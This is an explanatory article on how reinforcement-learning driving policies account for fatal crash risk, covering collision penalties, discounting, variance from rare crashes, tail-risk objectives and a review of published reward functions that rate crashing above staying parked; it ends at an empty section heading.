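# Fatal crash risk in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

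## How a driving policy is trained and what counts as a fatal risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used it for about a decade to teach simulated cars, and some real ones, when to brake, change lanes or give way. Fatal crash risk is the chance that a car driven this way kills somebody, in the car or outside it. The method doesn't account for deaths by default, so the people who design the training have to include the possibility of a death in the scores or handle it separately by setting a limit or forbidding certain actions.

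### A car at a crosswalk

Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert (2021), in *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a simple scene with one car, one pedestrian and an unmarked crosswalk on a two-lane street. At each time step, the driving program receives nine quantities that describe the scene, including the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, their relative position, the width of the street and the time-to-collision, which is the number of seconds until the two would meet if nothing changed. The program then picks one of six accelerations, ranging from an emergency stop (−9.8 metres per second squared) to a brisk increase in speed (+3). The *policy* is the rule for choosing an acceleration based on the scene, and a neural network implements it.

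The *reward* is the score for each step. The car loses 0.01 at every time step, another 0.05 if it is driving above the speed limit, and 10 if it hits the pedestrian. An *episode* is one such encounter, from the approach to the end, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. A car that gets through in 100 steps without speeding or hitting the pedestrian has a return of −1. If it waits 50 steps longer for the pedestrian, the return is −1.5. If it hits the pedestrian at step 60 and the episode stops there, the return is −10.6.

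Nobody can know in advance how a given encounter will go, so training aims to maximize the *expected* return, the average over many episodes, which depends on the probability of a crash. Driving on instead of waiting gains 0.5 but risks a penalty of 10, so it scores better whenever the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 5 per cent. Trumpp and colleagues state a stricter goal, the quickest passage for both parties with no collisions at all, and the penalty of 10 stands in for that condition. They say they chose the size of the penalties empirically, to keep training stable. In their tests, the trained car avoided every collision under most of the conditions.

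The collision penalty of −10 has no unit, and multiplying every reward by the same factor would not change how policies rank. The size of a penalty therefore matters only relative to the other rewards in the same scheme. In the scheme with the −10 penalty, a collision counts as much as 1,000 time steps. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains the pedestrian instead of the car, with +40 for reaching the far pavement, −120 for being hit and −3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle, so one collision offsets the reward for three successful arrivals.

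Most methods also *discount*: they count a reward for less the further off it lies. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return becomes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99. A collision penalty of 10 that lies three seconds ahead then counts as 7.4 now, and one that lies ten seconds ahead counts as 3.7. Lower γ to 0.95 and the penalty three seconds away shrinks to 2.1. So a setting that looks like a technical detail has a say in how heavily a distant pedestrian weighs on the decision to brake.

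The learning is easiest to follow in an older braking system for much the same situation, described in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). An episode starts when the car detects a pedestrian. It ends when the car stops or passes safely, when the pedestrian reaches the other side, or when the car comes within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian, which counts as a collision. Every tenth of a second, a network estimates the discounted return from each of four options (no braking, weak, medium, strong), and the car applies the option with the highest estimate. The training procedure then compares that estimate with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the new scene, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. A collision penalty therefore lowers the estimate for the last moment before impact first, then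 for the moment before that, until the network gives a low value to coasting while there is still room to stop.

### Why training happens in simulation

Chae and colleagues needed about 2,000 episodes before the scores stabilized. Those episodes could not be staged with real pedestrians on a street, because the car has not yet learned to brake when training begins. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers on driving policies in CARLA, an open-source simulator of streets, traffic, weather and sensors. They write that simulators became indispensable partly because real roads pose safety risks and the learner has to act in its surroundings instead of just watching. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still lists safe learning in the real world among the method's challenges.

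Simulation also makes it easy to run many tests. Chae and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each time-to-collision value. They found no collisions when the pedestrian stepped out more than 1.5 seconds before the car would reach them. At shorter times, some collisions occurred in cases where even full braking could not have stopped the car in time.

The drawback is that the pedestrian is also a program. In the simpler version by Trumpp and colleagues, the pedestrian starts crossing whenever the time-to-collision is at least 3 seconds and keeps the same pace to the other side, whatever the car does. Real people glance up, hesitate and run. They may also adapt to the cars. Trumpp and colleagues cite an argument, known as "crosswalk chicken", that pedestrians who know automated cars always stop will cross more recklessly. To capture some of this behavior, in another version they trained the pedestrian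 by reinforcement learning alongside the car. This improves on the scripted pedestrian but is still a guess about how people behave.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train a network to predict what the human did in each recorded scene. This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer, so it needs no reward and no penalty for a death. Any caution the network has comes from the drivers it copies. Imitation is weak in the second or two before a crash, because ordinary recordings contain very few such moments. A reinforcement learner can practice them thousands of times in simulation and can find responses that no recorded driver tried, but its caution depends entirely on what the reward counts. Delavari and colleagues describe systems that combine the two methods, using imitation to guide a reinforcement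 learner.

Learned policies differ in how much of the car they control. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) distinguishes three levels. A policy can choose manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a turn, and leave the rest to conventional software. It can plan the trajectory, meaning the path and speed over the next few seconds. Or it can issue the control commands for steering, throttle and brake directly. Both crosswalk systems issue control commands, but only for speed. The policy in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) works at a higher level. It sets a target speed, a sideways shift and a time in which to complete them, and an ordinary path planner and controllers carry this out. The level matters when interpreting crash results, because the conventional software beneath a policy may reduce the effect of its mistakes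 or add others. The crosswalk systems also receive the pedestrian's position directly, with a little noise, so they are never exposed to fatal perception errors such as a camera missing a person in the dark.

### From contact to death

A collision penalty puts a cost on contact, and most contacts kill nobody. Engineers usually define *risk* as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its *severity*, that is, how badly it would hurt a person. Li and Okhrin build their measure from the same two factors and apply it to the road users around the car as well as its own side. In its simplest form the total is

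$$R = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision that involves person *i* and $h_i$ is the harm that person would suffer, say from 0 for none to 1 for death. Li and Okhrin keep this quantity out of the reward and hold it under a limit of its own, which is called constrained learning.

Multiplying probability by harm loses information. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a scrape with harm 0.01 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death with harm 1 both score 0.00001. Summing over people loses more, because the total is the same whether the harm falls on a passenger or on a child at the kerb. Two policies with equal risk scores can therefore differ in how often they crash, how severe the crashes are and who is harmed.

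Many reward functions don't account for the severity of a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the simplest kind, a fixed penalty for any collision, is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Chae and colleagues recognised that a fixed penalty gives a car no reason to slow down once it can no longer avoid a collision, so they made their penalty grow with the square of the speed at impact. But with the numbers they chose, and with speed in metres per second as in the rest of their set-up, the penalty rises only from about 100.1 at 10 km/h to 102.8 at 60 km/h. This is an increase of less than 3 per cent across a range in which a pedestrian's chance of dying climbs steeply.

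What injures people is mostly the sudden change in their own velocity, which crash researchers call *delta-v*. It differs from the speed of the car. When two bodies collide and move on together, conservation of momentum splits the closing speed between them, and the lighter body takes the larger part. Say a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h:

$$\Delta v_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{1500}{1500 + 75} \times 50 \approx 48 \text{ km/h}, \qquad \Delta v_{\text{car}} = \frac{75}{1500 + 75} \times 50 \approx 2 \text{ km/h}$$

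The people in the car barely feel this crash, so a severity measure based only on the jolt to the ego vehicle, the car the policy controls, would rate it as trivial. If the car instead hit a stationary car of equal weight at the same 50 km/h, each car's speed would change by 25 km/h, and crumple zones and seat belts would protect the people in both.

Delta-v is the usual physical predictor of injury, and researchers have formulas that turn it into a probability. The outcome also depends on the person's age, the part of the body that takes the blow, and protection such as seat belts. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that 48 per cent of the passenger-vehicle occupants who died that year, and whose restraint use was known, were not wearing a belt or child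 restraint. Among occupants who survived fatal crashes, the figure was 13 per cent.

The same publication estimates that police reported 6.18 million crashes in 2024. About 1.68 million of them injured somebody without killing anyone, and 36,297, or one in 170, were fatal. Minor crashes often go unreported to the police, and the National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit organisation, puts the true number of crashes at about 13.1 million. Definitions of a fatal crash also differ, because people can die of their injuries days or months later. NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of the crash, while NSC counts them within a year.

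### Who is exposed, and how rarely

A policy failure can hurt three groups of people: those in the ego vehicle, those in other vehicles, and *vulnerable road users*, who have no car body around them. When the ego vehicle is empty, as when a robotaxi drives to its next customer, other people bear all the risk. Official statistics don't identify an ego vehicle, so they can't separate the first two groups, but they do show how unequal the consequences are for different road users. The death figures below come from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), and the last column gives injuries per death, calculated from the 2024 overview.

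| Group | Deaths in 2025 (estimate) | Share of all deaths | People injured for each death, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-vehicle occupants | 20,490 | 56% | 84 |
| Pedestrians | 6,529 | 18% | 10 |
| Motorcyclists | 5,758 | 16% | 14 |
| Cyclists | 1,148 | 3% | 48 |

Pedestrians and cyclists together made up 21 per cent of the 36,640 deaths. The ratios in the last column are approximate because they depend on which injuries get reported, but the eight-to-one gap between car occupants and pedestrians is too wide for reporting alone to explain. If a policy halves its collisions by avoiding minor crashes between cars but occasionally hits pedestrians as a result, it could easily kill more people than before.

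The newest official rate, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. Figures for the first half of a year tend to be low. In 2025, there were 17,175 deaths in the first half, and the quarterly counts in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* add up to 19,465 for the second. The full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 is therefore the better baseline. It is an average over all vehicles, roads and drivers, and includes deaths from alcohol-impaired driving, which accounted for 30 per cent of the total in 2024.

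At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a million trips of 10 km (6.2 miles) would result in 0.07 expected deaths, or one death in roughly 15 million trips. Counting only pedestrians and cyclists, there is one death in about 70 million trips. The chance that a particular car is involved in a fatal crash is somewhat higher, around one in 9.5 million trips on the 2024 figures, because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. Police-reported crashes of all kinds are far more common, at about 12 per million trips.

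A learner that drove a million ordinary trips at this rate would have about a 93 per cent chance of never encountering a death. For the same reason, a real fleet has to cover enormous distances before its fatality rate can be estimated reliably. Designers therefore make dangerous situations common in simulation. Chae and colleagues had the pedestrian step into the road in half of all training episodes, between 1.5 and 4 seconds before the car would reach them. Even then, collisions made up so little of the stored experience that training on uniform random samples of it never stabilised.

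## Why a rare fatal crash is hard to learn from

Chae and colleagues dealt with the shortage of collisions by staging more of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that because crashes are rare, a penalty large enough to prevent them also makes the returns vary so much that a program can hardly learn from those returns.

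### The penalty and its variance

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. An episode without a crash has a return between −1 and 1, higher if the car overtakes smoothly and lower if it stays stuck in its lane. An episode with a crash has a return of −r. If crashes happen with probability p, they add −pr to the expected return.

If the crash probability p is one in a billion and the crash penalty r is 1,000, crashes lower the expected return by a millionth. A policy that overtakes slightly more often by cutting in closer then earns a higher return even if it doubles the crash rate. To keep the crash probability down to p, designers have to set r far above 1/p. In the crosswalk scheme of Trumpp and colleagues, lowering the break-even point from 5 per cent to one in a billion would mean raising the penalty from 10 to 500 million.

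Now keep p at one in a billion and set r to 10 billion. The crash term becomes −10, which outweighs anything that can happen in ordinary driving. But the variance of the return, its average squared distance from the mean, grows too. Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper gives a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

The variance of the return is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. Crashes, which have probability p and a return of size r, contribute pr² to the mean squared return, and the mean return is at most pr + (1 − p) from zero. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, pr² is 100 billion, while the square of the mean is at most 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 316,000, even though every outcome except a crash scores between −1 and 1.

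A learner must estimate the true value, about −10, from samples. If it averages a million episodes, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them contains a crash, and the average then lies between −1 and 1. If at least one does contain a crash, the average drops to about −10,000 or lower, so the estimate is practically never close to the true value. To bring the typical error of the average down to 1, the learner needs 100 billion episodes.

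Improving the policy is harder than estimating its average return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a *policy gradient* method, which makes each action the car took more or less likely in proportion to the episode's return. A single crash multiplies that adjustment by 10 billion and applies it to every action in the episode, including the sensible ones. In their main example, an episode has about 250 decisions, ten a second for 25 seconds.

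The crash also has to occur before an algorithm can learn from it. This takes 1/p episodes on average, which the paper treats as a lower bound for any algorithm that works on the expected return. A billion 25-second episodes is about 800 years of driving.

One in a billion is a reasonable target. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, driving the 400 metres in one such episode a billion times would be expected to cause 2.7 deaths. However, the paper applies its figure to all accidents, not only fatal ones.

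Changing the size of the penalty r doesn't make crashes easier to learn from. Doubling r doubles both the crash term and its standard deviation, so the squared crash term divided by the variance stays at (pr)²/(pr²) = p. A designer who takes crashes out of the reward and limits their frequency separately no longer needs an enormous penalty, but still has to measure a probability of one in a billion somehow. Counting crashes would take about 12 billion episodes per policy to separate a policy with that crash rate from one with twice the rate by two standard errors.

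Engineers usually reduce the noise in a policy gradient by subtracting a *baseline*, a typical return, so that only unusually good or bad results change the policy. This leaves the average adjustment unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on what has happened up to the present scene, not on the action the car then takes. It barely helps with rare crashes, because with a baseline of −10, an ordinary episode scores about +10 and a crash scores −9,999,999,990. A baseline that varied with the scene could do better if it reflected which scenes tend to end in a crash, but the program would have to estimate it from the same episodes, almost none of which contain one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as the variance moving from the return to the baseline.

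### Desires and a planner with hard limits

Their remedy is to take safety out of the learned part. A neural network chooses what they call *desires*, and a planner that engineers write by hand turns the desires into a path:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

Here $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$ is the learned policy for choosing desires, θ denotes the network's adjustable weights, and $\pi^{(T)}$ is the planner, which is not learned.

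They illustrate this with a *double merge*, where traffic arrives from the left and the right, shares a stretch of road, and separates again. Many drivers want to cross to the other side, and a driver who fails to merge in time leaves on the wrong road. The desires are a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for every other car: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep a distance from it. The network first decides whether to change lanes, then whether to go, hold back, or "push" by driving on the line between two lanes, then what to do about speed, and finally how to treat each car. Splitting the decision also reduces the variance that comes from long episodes, because once the lane change is decided, the network can learn which cars to let in from episodes of 2 or 3 seconds instead of 25.

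The planner works with paths of ten points, a tenth of a second apart, and scores them by how well they fit the desires. If the label is "give way", for instance, a path scores worse when the car would reach the crossing point less than half a second after the other vehicle. The planner can accept a worse score on one desire for a better score on another, but it can't break the hard constraints, which rule out any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same moment. A badly chosen desire should then lead to a clumsy merge rather than a crash, and the reward no longer needs a term of −10 billion.

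This protection depends on accurate predictions and covers only the next second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the paper's example, an emergency stop at 9.8 metres per second squared takes 1.6 seconds. A one-second path can therefore be clear and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash just afterwards. The same three researchers later developed distance rules for such cases, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) raise a more general doubt about formal safety methods, which rest on assumptions such as a limit on how far the real world departs from the model. The same shortage of data makes it hard to check those assumptions against every rare event.

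The 2016 paper also does not measure how safe the combined system is. The researchers trained the network first by imitating human drivers and then in a simulator, where two groups of cars alternated between learning and serving as reference traffic for ten rounds. They provide videos of the result but no crash counts. Because the simulator, the planner and some of the data were proprietary, they call the work "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment".

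### Objectives that look at the bad tail

Another approach leaves safety to the learner but changes what it maximises. A cautious policy might score 0.5 in every episode, while a hasty one crashes in one episode out of 100, scoring −49 in that episode and 1 in each of the others. Both have a mean score of 0.5, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the mean, doesn't favour either.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages only the worst part of the returns:

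$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

where $q_\alpha(R)$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of episodes. If many episodes tie at that value, as they do here, only enough of them count to fill the fraction.

| Average taken over | Cautious policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst 25% | 0.5 | −1 |
| Worst 5% | 0.5 | −9 |
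| Worst 1% | 0.5 | −49 |

CVaR separates the two policies clearly because the hasty one crashes once in 100 episodes. If it crashed once in a billion, only one in 10 million of the episodes in the worst 1 per cent would be a crash, and the rest would be slow or awkward trips. With a penalty of 10 billion, crashes would contribute −1,000 to the CVaR, compared with −10 to the mean. A designer could get the same effect by using the mean and multiplying the penalty by 100, but the noise would grow with the penalty.

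Training on the tail also wastes data. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that standard CVaR training runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction, often 1 to 5 per cent. It can therefore miss good solutions. In their maze test, a short route sometimes passes a guard who demands a payment, and a longer route avoids the guard. The worst 5 per cent of episodes contain encounters with the guard and failures to arrive, but hardly ever the long route, so the policy never learns to take it. They fix this by starting with all episodes, gradually narrowing to the worst, and sampling difficult conditions more often. In a driving test, the resulting policy kept a safe gap to the car in front, while a policy trained on the mean had an accident and one trained with standard CVaR stayed too far back. *Boosting CVaR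 Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats the discarded episodes as the main weakness of CVaR training.

Theoretical lower bounds show that no algorithm can entirely avoid this difficulty. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) analyzes regret, the total shortfall against the best possible policy while learning. When a learner is judged on the worst fraction α of outcomes, its regret in the hardest cases grows with the square root of 1/α, so a tail 100 times thinner means ten times the regret. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) shows that if a learner cares only about the worst possible outcome, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to one over the probability of the rarest transition, even when it has a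 simulator it can start from any situation.

To use CVaR at every decision, a program needs to estimate the distribution of returns that an action may lead to. A *distributional critic* is a network that estimates this distribution, for example as a set of quantiles. Using one doesn't in itself make a car cautious. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distributional critic because it estimates the mean return more accurately. The policy then maximises that mean, and safety costs are handled separately.

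*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does optimise for the worst outcomes. At a simulated junction without traffic lights, a standard learner ended 21.1 per cent of its episodes in a collision or a traffic-rule violation, and a learner with a distributional critic ended 14.6 per cent that way. Averaging five critics and maximising CVaR, the average return over the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, lowered the rate to 10.1 per cent, and adding a safety filter lowered it to 4.5 per cent. The 14.6 per cent figure had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the gain from the tail objective is plausible but not firmly established. All these rates are many orders of magnitude above one in a billion. With a crash probability of 10 per cent and the experiment's collision penalty of 50, the variance is a little over 200, so the experiment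 is outside the range where the 2016 argument applies.

The tails that these critics learn may also be unreliable. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested them on small Atari-style games by restarting a game from the same position 2,000 times for each of two actions and comparing the real spread of results with the predicted one. The restarts refuted 40 to 95 per cent of the sharpest differences in risk that the critics predicted, depending on the game and method, and confirmed almost none. In one game, choosing by learned CVaR picked the safer action 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for choosing by the mean. In another, the figures were 34 per cent for CVaR and 63 per cent for the mean. The critics did learn the risks correctly in a test game where gambles were frequent and clearly displayed, but fatal crashes are neither. The percentages come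 from arcade games and can't be assumed to hold for traffic.

*Exponential* criteria weigh bad returns more and more steeply instead of cutting off a tail. A common form is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

where a larger β means more caution. At β = 0.1 the cautious policy still scores 0.5 and the hasty one −8.1. But a return of −10 billion would put a number into the exponential that ordinary computer arithmetic can't hold.

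Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, avoid choosing a penalty. They start from the probability that the system never leaves a set of safe states. This probability is the product of the chances of staying safe at each step, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum inside an exponential criterion. One controller maximises long-run survival while another handles performance. They object to limits on expected total cost because these spread the danger of one moment over a whole drive, whereas a collision happens in a single time step. Their tests used a grid world and a simple simulated car task. If the chance of leaving the safe states is one in a billion per step, the criterion changes by only about a billionth, and the learner still has to detect that change from data.

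### Where the argument gives way

The lemma and the 1/p bound assume that the learner encounters crashes as rarely as they happen on the road. In simulation, engineers can make crashes more frequent and reduce the penalty by the same factor, which statisticians call *importance sampling*. Suppose they stage dangerous situations until the car crashes in one episode out of ten, 100 million times the real rate. The penalty then falls from 10 billion to 100. The crash term still averages −10, but its variance drops from 100 billion to 900, so 900 episodes give as precise an estimate as 100 billion did before.

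The factor of 100 million depends on knowing how often the staged situation occurs on real roads, and a tenfold error in that frequency causes a tenfold error in the weight of a death. Importance sampling also becomes inefficient in complicated scenes, and Liu and Feng note that many methods handle only short scenes with few moving road users. Outside driving, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, with an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times for events rarer than one in 10 million. It measured how often a fixed model produces such events, which is easier than training a model to avoid them.

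Another proposal is to learn only from dangerous moments. Liu and Feng prove that if these make up one sample in a million, and the other samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, leaving out the others can cut the variance at least a millionfold. Their dense reinforcement learning, a method for testing cars against simulated traffic, builds on this result. The proof assumes that ordinary samples produce adjustments about as large as dangerous ones, which is reasonable early in training. This assumption fails with a crash penalty of 10 billion, because nearly all the variance then comes from the crashes themselves.

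Many designers oversample dangerous situations without correcting for how often they really occur, so the policy learns for a world more dangerous than the real one. This can still reduce crashes. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), policies trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65 per cent of tests, while those trained on generated dangerous scenes, chosen so that the car could survive and learn from them, crashed in 11.8 per cent. As a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from, and a network that predicts danger may forget the early ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a separate store of unsafe moments that supplies a fixed share of every training batch, though it can't supply a kind of crash that has never happened in training.

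Near misses can also provide information about crash risk. The 2016 example leaves this out, because its crash-free episodes carry no information about how close the car came to crashing. Li and colleagues reduce the reward when the nearest vehicle is less than 2 metres away, and reduce it further as the gap shrinks. If such a gap occurs once in 1,000 episodes, a billion episodes contain a million of them and perhaps one crash. *ScenePilot* (2026) similarly trains a network to estimate risk, using a distance-based signal and simulated traffic that provokes close encounters. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their article, add that learning from crashes alone would be misleading, because a learner also needs cases in which the car escaped a dangerous situation to find out which actions helped.

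But a small gap is a proxy for danger, and designers have to choose the proxy well. A rule that penalises small gaps gives the same penalty for passing 1.5 metres from a parked car at walking pace as for passing 1.5 metres from a moving one at speed, although the likely injuries differ greatly. Small gaps also give no warning of some fatal crashes. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its sensors may show a clear road until the impact.

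Driving more kilometres helps with the 1/p bound. At the US average rate, a billion kilometres of driving involve about seven deaths, so self-play experiments on the scale of Gigaflow, which cover such distances, could in principle include some. But distinguishing a policy with the average death rate from one with twice that rate takes around 1.8 billion kilometres for each policy, and ten times as much if both are ten times safer. Training has to make such comparisons repeatedly as the policy changes.

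The simulated driving also has to be realistic. Liu and Feng point out that when a dangerous manoeuvre has a probability of about one in a million, a tiny absolute error in a model of human behaviour can be fatal. A simulator can make such manoeuvres ten times too common, or leave them out, and still seem accurate in ordinary traffic. If the simulator never includes a person lying in the road, the car won't learn to stop for one, even after a trillion simulated kilometres.

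## How much published reward functions make a crash cost

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how large a collision penalty has to be before a rare crash outweighs ordinary driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked at the penalties researchers had chosen. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the authors.

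### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The simplest test of the ten reward functions compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, so a sound reward function should give the parked car the higher return. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison (in the tenth study, the simulated cars apparently couldn't collide). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

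| Task and year | Penalty for a collision | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | at most 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian, 50 for anything else | 16,900 | 0 |
| Racing game, 2018 | none | 532,980 | 0 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 10 | 673.9 | 0 |
| City driving, choice of manoeuvres, 2020 | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
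| City driving, direct control, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 |

In the last row, v is the car's speed at impact in metres per second. The appendix by Knox and colleagues lists that row's crash return as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only the formula's value leads to their final result.

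The seven reward functions that failed all add points at every time step for speed, distance covered or, in one case, the gap to other vehicles, but subtract the collision penalty only once. In the 2018 city study, a car at 60 km/h earns 600 points a second, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian equals what the car earns in a sixth of a second. The 2017 study, which introduced the CARLA simulator, gives one point per metre, and its penalty for wrecking the car cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The two reward functions that passed subtract points over time and give none for movement itself.

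Rewarding every step also makes the relative size of the crash penalty depend on how many steps the simulator runs per second. At 30 steps a second instead of 10, the reward for each second of driving triples while the collision penalty stays the same. For the motorway study, Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps a second because the study's first author didn't know how long a step lasted in simulated time.

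Another flaw in rewarding every metre equally is that a car that crashes halfway gets credit for half a journey, which is of little use to the passenger. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others. Both services make the same average progress, but the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

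Even with a low crash penalty, a car can have a strong reason to arrive safely, so these results don't mean that the trained cars sought out crashes. In the 2020 study with direct control, a completed trip scores 1,200 and a crash halfway scores 599. The low penalty matters most when the safe alternative is to wait or to give up the trip. Knox and colleagues also point out that the racing game was never meant to model road safety. They had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several of the studies, but most of the gaps in the table are wide enough that other reasonable assumptions wouldn't change the order.

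These numbers partly reflect how researchers set them. Eight teams described their process, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the trained policy drove satisfactorily. This tuning can produce good behaviour in one simulator without anyone working out how many crashes would be acceptable under the reward function. At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded driving rules of thumb, such as staying near the lane centre. These can conflict with safety. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

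### The indifference point

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still tolerate a great many crashes. To find out how many, suppose that a share *p* of trips reaches the destination and the rest end in a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrival}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

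This *p* is the break-even success rate, and the corresponding crash rate, 1 − *p*, is the *indifference point*. If the car crashes more often than that, it scores better by staying parked. The number of successful trips per crash at this point is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrival}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving. If a full trip has length *L* and crashes happen halfway through, the car drives *L* × (*p*/(1 − *p*) + ½) per crash.

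In the junction study, arriving scores 0.8, staying parked −1 and crashing −10.1. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked if more than 83 per cent of crossings succeed (9.1/10.9), or about five for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car needs to cover more than 110 metres between crashes. In the crowd study, where arriving scores −31.4, the break-even success rate is 96 per cent, or 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, a total of about one kilometre.

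Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crash rates of US drivers. As a deliberately low standard, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, the increase in risk an earlier study found for drivers over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, from the crowd study, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score better than a parked car. The seven that failed the first test have no indifference point, because driving scores better than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash.

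The comparison with human drivers is rough because simulators count every contact, whereas many minor crashes are never reported to the police, and because 40 metres through a crowd is harder than 40 metres of average road. But the NSC estimate of all US crashes is only about twice the police-reported number, so under-reporting explains little of a 2,000-fold gap. The result for the crowd study also depends on the speed at impact. Knox and colleagues used the average speed of 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. At 5 metres per second, the same formula gives a penalty of 25,500 and an indifference point of about 11.5 km per crash, which is 11 times as strict as the result at 1.35 metres per second but still about 180 times as lenient as the drunk teenager's record.

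The same equation gives the crash penalty needed for the indifference point to match the average human crash rate. US drivers average about 12 police-reported crashes per million trips of 10 km, or about one per 83,000 trips, so the penalty must be about 83,000 times the reward for arriving. If arriving is worth 25 points, the penalty must be about 2 million. About one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal, so there is one fatal crash in roughly 14 million trips. Matching that rate requires a penalty of about 350 million for a fatal crash.

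### Penalties that depend on speed or on who is hit

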